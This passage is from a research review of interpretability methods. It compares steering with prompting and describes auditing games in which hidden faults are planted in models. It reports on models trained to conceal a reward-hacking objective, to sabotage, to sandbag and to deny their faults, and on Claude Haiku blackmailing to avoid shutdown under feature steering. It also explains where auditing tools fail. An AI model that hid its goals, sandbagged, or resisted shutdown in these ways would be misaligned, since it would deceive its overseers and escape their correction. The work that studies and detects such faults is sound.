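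Each method then responded to ten requests per concept. Five served to choose the steering strength and the other five to measure the result. GPT-4o-mini rated every response 0, 1 or 2 for containing the concept ($c$), following the request ($r$) and fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/f},$$

or zero if any rating is zero. Ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give 3/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5.

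Jørgensen and Hansen give two examples from their use of the benchmark. They asked a model how to say "good evening" in French while steering it with a latent for alcohol. It answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning about excessive drinking. The answer got 1 for fluency, 2 for the concept and 2 for following the request, for an overall score of 1.5. While steering with a latent for China, they asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, and the model described the sights of Beijing. That answer got 2 for the concept and 1 for fluency, but 0 for following the request, so its overall score was 0.

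These are the overall scores on the larger Gemma model:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.186 | 0.143 |

The SAE average of 0.191 means that at least 81% of the responses scored zero, because a response scores at least 1 unless one of its ratings is zero. Those responses left out the concept, ignored the request or made no sense.

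Wu and colleagues measured detection by AUROC. Averaged over both models and all four layers, difference in means scored 0.942 and a linear probe 0.940. The SAE latent with the matching label scored only 0.695, below the 0.914 of a classifier based only on which words occurred. Choosing the latent with labelled examples raised the SAE's score to 0.917. It did not improve steering, as the last two rows of the table show, so a latent can be good at recognising a concept and still be useless for producing it.

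### Latents that change the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, offer an explanation. Some latents mainly recognise patterns in the text the model reads, while others mainly make it more likely to write certain words, and few do both. One latent in the smaller Gemma model was active on the word "primary", but when the researchers amplified it strongly, the model only repeated "school". A latent in a later layer promoted the word "hair", and when it was amplified to the right strength, the model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

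The researchers devised a score to find latents of the second kind. They multiply a latent's decoder weights by the model's output weights to get the 20 tokens that the latent most directly promotes. Then they give the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and strongly amplify the latent. If the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens now has rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, they compute

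$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p.$$

The output score is this value minus the value without amplification. Nobody has to supply labelled examples of a concept.

When Arad and colleagues kept only latents with an output score of at least 0.1, SAE steering scored 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, about three times the published AxBench figures. The filter accounts for only part of this increase, and for a quarter of it at layer 31. Without the filter, their SAEs already scored 0.293 and 0.387, perhaps because the researchers drew different requests or because the judge is unstable.

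The filter also limits the new averages to concepts whose latents passed, whereas the published scores for prompting and fine-tuning cover all concepts. Even with this advantage, the SAEs scored only about half as high as prompting. A user whose concept has a rejected latent still cannot steer with the SAE.

### The 2026 rebuttal

Jørgensen and Hansen gave their paper a bolder title, in which SAEs "*can* outperform simple baselines". They suspected that SAEs had performed poorly because of bad labels, so they used human labels instead. Their data came from eleven forums on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball".

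They counted a latent as flagging a post if the share of the post's tokens on which it was active passed a threshold. For each latent, they looked for the tag that best matched the posts it flagged. They dropped tags that occurred fewer than 50 times and latents with a low output score, and kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag. They tuned the steering strength separately for each pair, generating 20 responses at each of 20 strengths.

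On several forums, the selected latents scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, far above the original SAE results, but prompting still scored highest. The comparison with LoRA is loose because the LoRA score came from AxBench's concepts, not the new tags. Jørgensen and Hansen did run prompting on the new tags, and its score also rose, possibly because the tags were easier to understand. LoRA might have improved for the same reason.

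Steering with latents scored almost as high as prompting on the rating for the concept alone, so the remaining gap came mainly from responses that were less fluent or less relevant to the request. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with latents as controlled damage to the model, which they think makes it less useful in a product.

The researchers also doubted the judge. When steered with a latent labelled "spain", the model wrote a Spanish comment in some code, but the judge gave it zero for the concept. In a small trial, Danish students rated some aspects more generously than GPT-4o-mini did, but the trial showed no clear bias towards one method. The results may not apply to other models, since the researchers could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the SAEs available for it.

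The SAE in this method is still unsupervised, but the rest of the method relies on supervision. Users' tags decide which latents to use and what to call them, the judge's ratings set the steering strength, and the researchers adjusted their thresholds after looking at the ratings. They guarded against overfitting by leaving one of the two layers and four of the forums out of this tuning. But anyone who has hundreds of tagged posts about baseball could make a steering vector directly from them. A practitioner would need to know how the two approaches compare, and the paper doesn't test a vector made from the same posts.

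Jørgensen and Hansen also start from the latents and keep the topics that fit. Someone who wants to steer usually starts with a topic, and the SAE may not have a latent for it. The experiment is better evidence for a different claim, that some latents cause what their labels describe. A researcher can check a label by steering with the latent and seeing what happens, and prompting is not an alternative for that purpose.

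### Predicting which latent will steer

Anthropic's interpretability team has the same difficulty in its own investigations, where several latents often look alike but only one affects the model. In *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) asked Claude what colour grass is and found two latents that both seemed to represent green. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect.

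The researchers found the difference by looking at which later latents each one influenced. The latent that had no effect fed into latents for the colour codes that programmers use. When the researchers suppressed it and asked the model for the code for green, the model gave the code for blue.

To test whether this kind of information helps in general, the researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents. In each group, only one latent steered the model on a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates and scored the rankings on a scale where 0 means the right latent always came first and random guessing averages 0.5. Given the passages that most activated each latent, Opus scored 0.457. Adding the tokens that each latent promotes made little difference, at 0.446. Adding the connections to later latents instead improved the score to 0.381, and all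 three kinds of information together improved it to 0.355.

For a group of four, 0.355 corresponds to an average position of about 2.1 for the right latent, compared with 2.5 for guessing. The gain is modest and comes from only ten groups. Goel and colleagues also picked groups of latents whose usual descriptions looked alike, which partly explains why those descriptions did so poorly.

In their most relevant example for alignment, Claude Haiku 4.5 could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Haiku normally recognises that the scenario is a test and refuses. Of several latents related to desperation, only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation instead of discussing it, and amplifying that one made the model blackmail. Prompting would be a poor substitute because the question was which internal feature could produce the behaviour.

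### Vectors trained for steering

Researchers have also tried to catch up with prompting by training better vectors on labelled examples. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), from a Stanford group that overlaps with the one behind AxBench, introduced the RePS method. RePS trains a vector to make responses that contain the concept more likely than ordinary responses to the same request. It scored 0.756 on the smaller Gemma model, above prompting's 0.698, but only 0.892 on the larger one, where prompting scored 1.075.

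Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, made two further changes. Researchers usually train a vector's direction and then choose its strength by trial and error, but Bao and colleagues train both together. They also add the vector only at the first two and last two tokens of the prompt, and not in the response. The table compares this with adding a vector at every token. It also gives the models' accuracy on a set of maths problems when they have to include a concept in the answer.

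| | AxBench, Gemma 2B | AxBench, Gemma 9B | AxBench, Qwen 32B | Maths, Gemma 2B | Maths, Gemma 9B | Maths, Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | | | | 79.0% | 93.0% | 97.0% |
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 | 61.0% | 88.6% | 93.4% |
| Vector at every token | 0.769 | 0.886 | 0.982 | 5.6% | 4.2% | 6.9% |
| Vector at four tokens | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 | 50.3% | 66.8% | 79.2% |

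On AxBench, applying the vector at four tokens beats prompting on the smallest and largest models but loses on the one in between. The lead on Qwen is small and was measured on 100 concepts instead of 500. On the maths problems, whose prompts were around 1,000 tokens long, prompting preserved more accuracy on every model and was also more successful at including the concept. Applying the vector at every token almost eliminated the models' ability to do maths, which a benchmark of short everyday requests would not reveal.

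Prompting did worst when Bao and colleagues added to the user's request a demand that the model leave the concept out. Vectors added at every token held up best, but they also reduced the model's abilities the most. According to Zhengxuan Wu, RePS vectors trained to suppress a concept also resist attacks that defeat a written instruction. This robustness is a practical reason to use steering even where it scores lower than prompting on AxBench, provided the developer can accept some loss of ability.

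Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, tried to learn from prompting itself. They ran the same response through a model with and without the steering instruction, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The instruction had a strong effect at some tokens and hardly any at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector pushes equally hard everywhere. They therefore let the activations $h$ at each token determine how strongly to add the vector $u$:

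$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha \,\max(0,\; w \cdot h + b)\, u.$$

The method trains $w$, $b$ and $u$ on responses in which prompting worked. It did better than earlier kinds of activation steering on three benchmarks and compared favourably with prompting on AxBench. But training requires a model that follows the instruction at least some of the time, so it would be hard with a model that resists the instruction.

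None of these trained vectors depends on an SAE. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) tests a method that does use sparse features. The task is to get models to respond at six levels of thinking, such as "Understand" and "Evaluate", from a scale used in education. With AxBench-style scoring, the method did best on five of the six levels. Its lead over the dense alternative was often slight, for example 0.950 to 0.907 on one level and 1.399 to 1.389 on another, so most of the performance did not depend on the features being sparse.

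### A baseline that improved

Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja describe a project at Google DeepMind in which steering outperformed prompting at first but later did worse. They trained vectors to make Gemini 1.5 choose true answers over false ones on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. On the first version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, putting 256 example questions in the prompt raised accuracy from 74.6% to 78.8%. A vector trained on the same 256 questions raised accuracy by 16 points.

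Then Google updated the model. The vector worked as well as before, raising accuracy from 75% to 92.6%, but putting the 256 examples in the prompt now raised it to 95%. The 2.4-point gap could easily be chance, since the test set had only 256 questions. Still, the vector had lost its lead of about twelve points because the new model was much better at learning from examples. A team inside Google that had strongly preferred the steered model to one with a written instruction changed its mind after the update.

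Turner and Kurzeja ended the project and called the result largely negative. They found that an apparent improvement on a second test came from reversed labels, and they came to doubt that TruthfulQA measured truthfulness at all. Turner acknowledged that Ryan Greenblatt, who took part in the 2023 dialogue on the usefulness of interpretability, had been more sceptical and closer to right.

AxBench shows a similar shift between models of different sizes. On the smaller Gemma, LoReFT and prompting effectively tied, at 0.701 and 0.698. On the larger one, LoReFT rose to 0.777 and prompting to 1.075. But in the tests by Bao and colleagues, prompting scored slightly lower on the much larger Qwen model, and their best vector overtook it. Researchers therefore have to compare steering and prompting again on each new model.

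## Whether interpretability tools help find planted faults

In the comparisons of detection and steering, researchers knew in advance which concept they were looking for. A safety audit is harder, because nobody knows what is wrong with the model, or whether anything is. To test tools for this job, one team of researchers secretly trains a fault into a model, and an auditor tries to work out what it is. Because the team knows the answer, it can score the auditor's guess, then repeat the test with different tools to see how much each one helps.

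### Trojans in an image classifier

In an early version of this game, described in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Stephen Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted twelve trojans in a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. A trojan is a learned association between a trigger and a wrong answer. Four of the triggers were small patches, such as a smiley emoji that made the network answer "bullfrog". Four were visual styles, such as an elephant-skin texture that made it answer "ice cream". The other four were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which made it answer "cicada" about 31% of the time.

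The researchers planted each patch or style by altering one training image in 3,000. An ordinary test set can't reveal such a trigger, because no test photograph contains it. It might reveal the ordinary objects, since the researchers planted those by relabelling photographs that already contained a fork or an apple, and a test set would presumably include a few more. But a few extra errors would hardly change the overall score, and nobody would know to look for them.

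Saliency maps, like test sets, are limited to images that somebody already has. Casper and colleagues tested 16 saliency methods on images that contained the patches, which gave the methods an unrealistic advantage. Most still struggled to beat a simple edge detector at locating the patch.

The main experiment tested nine methods of generating images that push the network towards a particular wrong answer. The researchers showed the images from each method to 100 people, who had to pick the trigger from eight options. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and people scored no higher than 50% with any single method. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine methods and did best, though the difference could have been chance. No method worked for the style triggers.

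The task was easier than real debugging because the methods were aimed from the start at the wrong answer the trojan produced, people were shown a list that included the trigger, and networks tend to learn trojans unusually strongly. The study also lacked a simple baseline, such as pasting pictures of common objects into photographs and noting which ones changed the network's answer. It therefore shows which interpretability methods do better than others, but not whether any of them beats simple alternatives, which is Casper's own test.

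*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a public competition that followed. One challenge was to beat the earlier record of 49% on the twelve trojans, and a team led by Jieun Yun did so. The other was to identify, by any means, four more triggers that the organisers had kept secret. Of the five entries, two named all four objects (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant), two named three, and one named only the spoon. Style triggers remained unsolved.

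Both entries that found every planted fault compared the faulty network with a clean one. For example, Angus Nicolson's method listed the concepts that affected the faulty network's answer more than the clean network's. This approach is sensible, but an auditor of a commercial language model may not have a version known to be free of the fault.

### Anthropic's auditing game

In 2025 Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic played the game with a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe and asking for tips. All the habits came from one objective, which the model had learned to conceal. Sheshadri and colleagues describe the objective as reward hacking, which means getting high marks from whatever grades the model in ways its developers did not intend. Four teams of people investigated the model, and three found the objective.

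This is better evidence that auditing can work than that anyone can read a motive from a model's activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that when interpretability tools had helped an auditor win this game, they did so by helping to trace the odd behaviour to the training data that caused it. In practice, such data might be extremely rare, or no particular data might be responsible. A developer who has the data can also search it without interpretability tools.

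Four teams are too few to compare tools, and people who have learned what the planted fault is can't repeat the test. Anthropic therefore built AI agents to do the auditing. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that one of them, which holds hundreds of probing conversations with a model at once, found seven of ten planted behaviours.

An auditor also has to avoid flagging harmless models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person and an auditing agent examined three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and two harmless ones. They caught all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. However, a method that wrongly flags half of all harmless models would still have a 25% chance of clearing both. The saboteurs also had no training in hiding what they did.

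*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) also used harmless decoys, in a game about models that deliberately underperform. To prove that a model was holding back and hadn't lost the ability, its makers had to show that it scored at least ten percentage points higher on some task when given a password. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, talking to the models was not enough to identify the underperformers.

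### What a tool adds for an AI investigator

*AuditBench* made the comparison much larger. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, secretly favouring Russia's interests, and inventing citations. They planted each one in two ways, by training Llama 3.3 70B either on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour or on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one harsher than the other, for a total of 56 models.

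The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the target and use one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran every combination of tool and model 16 times.

Three of the tools used the model in unusual ways without looking inside it. They let the investigator make the model continue raw text, write the user's next message, or finish an answer the investigator had begun. In the automated versions, another AI model wrote up to 100 varied starting points and returned all the results together.

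| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, automated | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, automated | 53.2% |
| Supplying the first words, automated | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without automation | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from a separate auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

Tools that used the model's internals helped only on the easiest targets. On models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models trained on conversations, they made almost no difference, and after the harsher training they lowered the success rate by three or four points. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

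Automation clearly mattered a lot, since the same three tools were useless without it. The SAE tool only gave the investigator a fixed report on 50 general prompts, so the investigator couldn't use it to test a specific suspicion. The SAEs also came from the original Llama model, so they may have had no latent for a behaviour added later. The results are better evidence about these tools than about how much information the activations contain.

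One planted behaviour was scepticism about laws to regulate AI. On one model with this behaviour, the investigator succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with SAEs, whose latents pointed to AI governance and criticism of government. But the investigator succeeded in 15 with a tool that automatically supplied the first words of the model's replies. The researchers had also used this model while tuning their tools, so all of these figures may be somewhat too high.

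Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the investigator. They gave the tool's output to a language model that had to guess the behaviour straight away. Separately, they asked a model that already knew the answer whether the output contained strong evidence. Some tools did well on these tests but failed to help the investigator. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

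The investigator often ignored a tool, and it never used the raw-text tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Other tools misled it. When the researchers steered models towards honesty, the models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on those. The investigator could also miss the meaning of the right evidence. One target cheated on programming problems by writing code that only worked for the test cases. The SAE showed latents about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code.

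Someone who already knew the answer would have recognised that evidence easily, so a tool that looks good in a demonstration can still be of little help in an audit. A more capable investigator than Haiku 4.5 might learn more from the SAE, but it would probably also ask better questions in ordinary conversation, so the advantage of having the tool could shrink.

### Models that don't explain themselves

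If a model reveals its fault when asked in the right way, an internal tool may seem useful only because it prompted the investigator to ask. *Pando* was designed to rule this out. The researchers trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by a secret rule. For example, a model might decide whether to evade oversight based on the risk and whether anyone was keeping logs. Each decision came with ten facts, and the rule used one to four of them. Some models learned to explain their rule correctly, some learned no explanation, and some learned to give a confident explanation based on the wrong facts.

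An AI agent saw ten decisions by each model, with or without the output of one tool, and had to predict the others. The paper proves a limit on how much a tool can help. Let $D$ be the ten examples, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new case and $Y$ the model's decision on it. If $\text{Acc}^\star$ is the best accuracy anyone could achieve with the given information, then

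$$0 \le \text{Acc}^\star(D,V,W) - \text{Acc}^\star(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}.$$

The quantity $I$ measures what the tool reveals about the decision beyond the examples, the explanation and the case. If $I$ is zero, the tool can't help. If it is 0.005 nats (a fair coin toss carries 0.69), the tool can add at most five percentage points. A good explanation from the model leaves less for the tool to reveal.

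In the experiments, asking models to explain themselves worked at least as well as every internal tool when their explanations were correct. When models gave no explanation or a false one, gradient methods, which estimate how much each fact affects the decision, raised accuracy by three to five points. SAEs, circuit tracing and the "logit lens", which translates a middle layer's activations into likely next words, gave no reliable benefit.

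The researchers' analysis suggests that gradients pick out the facts that drive the decision, whereas the other tools mostly show which facts are present. The best-performing tools are closely related to saliency maps, though the plain gradient had passed the random-weights check that some of the other saliency methods failed. The gain of three to five points is small, given that the tools had simple rules to find and clearly labelled facts to choose from.

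### Tools that describe activations in words

An SAE gives an investigator a long list of labels to interpret, while newer tools produce sentences. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained theirs on about a million examples. These consisted of questions about the instructions a model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words before or after the point where the activations came from.

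The oracles were tested on models with secrets, most of them from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025). Each model in one set of 20 hints at a secret word without ever using it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier internal method. On another task, in which a model follows a hidden instruction, the oracle's lead was smaller, at 59% to 52%. When methods that only prompt the model were included in the comparison, the oracle matched or beat the best other method on three of four tasks.

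The main worry about these tools is that they may just reconstruct the text the model was reading and answer from that, which would add nothing for someone who already has the text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) says this makes them hard to evaluate. Karvonen and colleagues tried to rule this out by training models on facts about 100 invented people and giving the oracle activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name. The oracles correctly answered questions about details such as the person's favourite food about 14% of the time on open models, compared with about 5% for an untrained model, and 35% of the time on Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracles therefore read something that isn't in the text, but they are often wrong and don't indicate when they are unsure.

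Oracles need training questions with known answers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) does without them. It resembles an SAE, except that a passage of English takes the place of the list of latents. One copy of the language model describes an activation in words, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train the two together and score them by

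$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2},$$

where $h$ is the real activation, $\hat h$ the rebuilt one and $\bar h$ the average of all activations. Always guessing the average scores 0 and a perfect copy scores 1. Their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Anthropic gave an NLA to an AI auditor investigating the model with the chocolate recipes, this time without access to the training data. The auditor found the hidden motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% without the NLA, even when it had other interpretability tools. This is a clear improvement on a task where the earlier tools had worked only with the help of the training data, but the result comes from a single model and the auditor still failed in at least 85% of attempts.

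NLAs also generate false details. In one case an NLA described a text as containing the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which did not appear in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false details usually fit the general theme, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Anthropic therefore reads the descriptions for themes and looks for independent confirmation.

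The training objective helps explain these errors. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether a true description gives a better reconstruction than a false one. The true description did better in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other activations. It did better in only 56% to 64% of comparisons with fluent versions of itself in which one, two or four claims were false, where chance would give 50%. Changing one token moved the reconstruction by 1.6 degrees, but the reconstruction was already 22 degrees away from the real activation. The score therefore depends mostly on whether the description has the right subject, and a false detail barely lowers it.

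Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that with more training, descriptions of a model's activations become more useful for predicting what the model will do but also contain more unsupported details. They proposed finding the range of activations that would fit a description instead of a single one, which slowed the growth of false details without making the descriptions less useful for prediction. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, also reduced false claims. They let the autoencoder use several layers and tokens at once, and they built tests based on auditing, such as detecting when a model has silently fabricated something. Scores on all of these tests rose early in training, but some fell when training went on too long.

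### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

In August 2026, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues at Anthropic tested these tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, they had an AI agent look for surprising behaviour in ordinary transcripts and then edit the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma made a coding mistake, apparently because the names in the code were misleading. If so, renaming them should prevent the mistake. The researchers could check such predictions by running the model 30 times on each version of the prompt.

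The researchers then showed Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some copies of Opus could also use an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE. The researchers had picked these tools because each had helped in games with planted faults, but Opus predicted no better with any of them than from the transcript alone. The result held for two target models and for predictors from three model families. The tools' outputs usually described both the behaviour and the feature of the prompt that might have caused it, but Opus could already see both. The outputs hardly ever stated that the feature caused the behaviour.

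These results don't show that the tools only work on planted faults, because the task was also different. In an auditing game the auditor has to find a hidden fault, whereas here the behaviour was already known and the task was to identify its cause. Karvonen and colleagues add that most of the behaviours were simple, and that Anthropic normally uses the tools to investigate what a model believed. But they say these findings often imply a causal claim. For example, finding that a model thought it had permission to bypass a restriction is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed it without that belief. They recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive.

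An NLA helped explain at least one fault that nobody had planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model persistently represented the user as a non-native English speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had not. The discovery was useful, but nobody measured how quickly a search of the training data for mismatched languages would have found the same problem.

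Planting a fault can also make it artificially easy for internal tools to find, because of the traces that Minder and colleagues described. To reduce this effect, Karvonen and colleagues used models whose training data was at least half ordinary conversation. Planting can make faults easier to find with purely behavioural tools too. On the *AuditBench* models trained on documents, having the model continue raw text succeeded more than 80% of the time, perhaps because the models reproduced parts of documents that described their own fault. A model that develops a fault naturally may never have read a description of it.

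The difficulty of the game therefore depends heavily on how the fault was planted. Averaged over all tools, investigators succeeded on 51.3% of runs with the easiest type of *AuditBench* model and 22.2% with the hardest. On the hardest type, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which type is most like a future model whose fault arose without being planted, so they advise testing tools on many types.

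### Why deception is hard to label

Games with planted faults at least have a known right answer. Testing a deception detector requires examples that are definitely deceptive and others that are definitely honest, and Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), all at Google DeepMind, argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have them. They focus on strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve something.

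Much deceptive behaviour is simpler than strategic lying. A dog may whine at the door as if it needs to go out, and then play in the garden. It may understand that it is fooling its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. Watching what it does when the owner is obviously sceptical would help to tell which. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice has probably learned a reflex rather than a plan to mislead them. A detector's success or failure on this model might therefore not carry over to a model that lies strategically.

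Role-play makes labelling harder still. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark of honesty, the model plays a Secret Service agent guarding documents under the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied it, but wrote the scene like a novel, describing its posture and steady voice. MASK would count this as dishonest, although Gemini may not have meant to fool anyone. When the researchers asked Gemini who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher, though the question itself may have drawn attention to how artificial the prompts were.

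A prompt can also change what a model believes. After the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, they had great difficulty convincing it otherwise. If Gemini then says it is Qwen, it may be sincere, in which case labelling the statement a lie would be a mistake.

Smith and colleagues had hoped that planting would help here too. Researchers could train a belief into a model and then train the model to lie about it. But they would first have to check that the model really held the belief, and they would have less evidence of this as the model got better at hiding it. A partial solution is to choose a belief that affects other behaviour. For example, some of the secret-keeping models deny knowing the user's gender but still adapt their answers to it.

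Another option is to label a model as deceptive when its written reasoning states an intention to deceive. This works fairly well for current models, which seem to need written reasoning for complicated deception. But it mislabels a model as honest whenever the model deceives without writing down that intention.

Deception detectors may still work. A detector trained on simple lies might generalise to strategic ones, but nobody could show that it had, and a company would want that evidence before delaying a release because of an alarm. The authors see some promise in studying agents that take actions, because these can contradict what the agent reports. Even then, researchers would have to work out whether the agent had a plan or had merely learned a habit that its training rewarded.

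## Whether benchmark scores show that an explanation is true

A method can be useful even if its account of the network is wrong. In the tests of SAE probes, one latent picked out Italian places almost perfectly, although its automatic label was about scientific authors. A correct account can also fail to help with the task. In 2023 two researchers worked out convincingly how a small network labelled pairs of numbers, but this didn't help them with the challenge, which was to find the program that had produced the network's training labels.

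Most comparisons of detection and steering measure usefulness. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that how well an explanation fits a model is also a well-defined question. It is hard to answer in practice because ordinary networks have no known correct explanation to compare against.

### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed a general test to replace the different checks that researchers devised for each paper. A researcher writes the explanation as a diagram of simple steps and states which part of the network carries out each step. If the diagram is right, many of the network's activations can be replaced with activations from other inputs without hurting its performance. The test makes all these replacements at once and measures how much performance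 drops.

Suppose a network receives three numbers and should answer yes if either of the first two is greater than 3. According to the explanation, part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the results, and part C does nothing important. A should then get the same result on (5, 6, 7) as on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. The tester can therefore replace A's activations on the first input with its activations on the second. C's activations can come from any input. If the network's answers get worse after these replacements, the explanation has missed something.

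Redwood scored the result by the network's loss $L$, a measure of its average error:

$$\text{performance recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{shuffled labels}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled labels}} - L_{\text{original}}}.$$

The score is 100% if the network does as well as before, and 0% if it does no better than it would with the right answers shuffled.

The researchers tried this on a small network that checks whether brackets are balanced. Their full explanation described how three attention heads worked and recovered 72%. Less detailed versions recovered 84% and 88%. They also tested the usual account of how induction heads copy earlier text, which recovered only 35%. The score rose to 86% after they revised the account to let the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and to include several other routes by which information reached them.

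The induction result is a good example of what the test can do, because researchers had widely accepted the simpler account. But the bracket results show that a vaguer explanation can get a better score. In the extreme case, someone could say only that the whole network computes its answer from its input, and that explanation would pass the test.

False explanations can pass too. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tests the method on small programs whose workings are known. One program adds up a list of numbers but always adds 2 too many. The last number in the list is either 1 or −1, equally often. A false explanation says that the program ignores this number, so scrubbing replaces it at random. Half the time the replacement is the same number and the error stays at 2. In a quarter of cases the replacement cancels the error, and in another quarter it raises the error to 4. The average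 doesn't change:

$$0.5 \times 2 + 0.25 \times 0 + 0.25 \times 4 = 2.$$

The false explanation therefore gets full marks. Anyone who looked at the errors on individual lists would notice the problem, which is less likely to occur with a network that makes few mistakes. The method usually worked well in another experiment, where the explanations gave the order in which a program added four digits. Explanations that got more of the order wrong scored worse.

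Casper found causal scrubbing exciting, but warned in *EIS V*, a post from his 2023 series, that it can only be as good as the hypotheses people give it. Some researchers had searched automatically for parts of a network to scrub away, but Casper regarded this search as just network compression. He thought loose hypotheses might still be good enough to flag unusual behaviour.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's inventors, became much more pessimistic. A few months after publication, he wrote that he didn't really know what the scores meant. An explanation that recovers half the performance might be mostly right with minor gaps, or basically wrong. He later described the project's main contribution as negative results, which had led Redwood to give up interpretability research. He doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy, and recommended testing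 methods on downstream tasks instead. Another commenter replied that the published explanation of modular addition had held up quite well under scrubbing, though that network is a toy.

Nanda liked the approach but worried that it set too strict a standard for what counts as a circuit. Whether this complaint is fair depends on what the researcher claims. A score of 35% refutes the claim to have explained induction fully, but the researcher may still have found one of the main routes.

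### The challenge to recover two programs

In February 2023 Casper trained two small networks on labels from secret programs and challenged people to recover the programs. He had complained that researchers chose tasks that suited their methods, and here he set the tasks himself. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both challenges, which took them about 24 working hours each, not counting further tests and writing up.

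The first network sorted pictures of handwritten digits into two classes. In *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn identified 48 neurons in one layer that responded to pictures resembling a particular image of a 1, and 31 that responded to pictures resembling the same image with black and white reversed. The other 121 neurons in that layer did nothing. If either group was active enough, the network chose class 1.

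Casper's program had used the total difference in brightness between each picture and that image. Very small and very large differences meant class 1, and everything in between meant class 0. The solvers' formula looks different because it multiplies pixels instead of subtracting them, but the two are nearly the same. If $x_i$ is a pixel of the picture, between 0 and 1, and $c_i$ is the matching pixel of a purely black-and-white image, then

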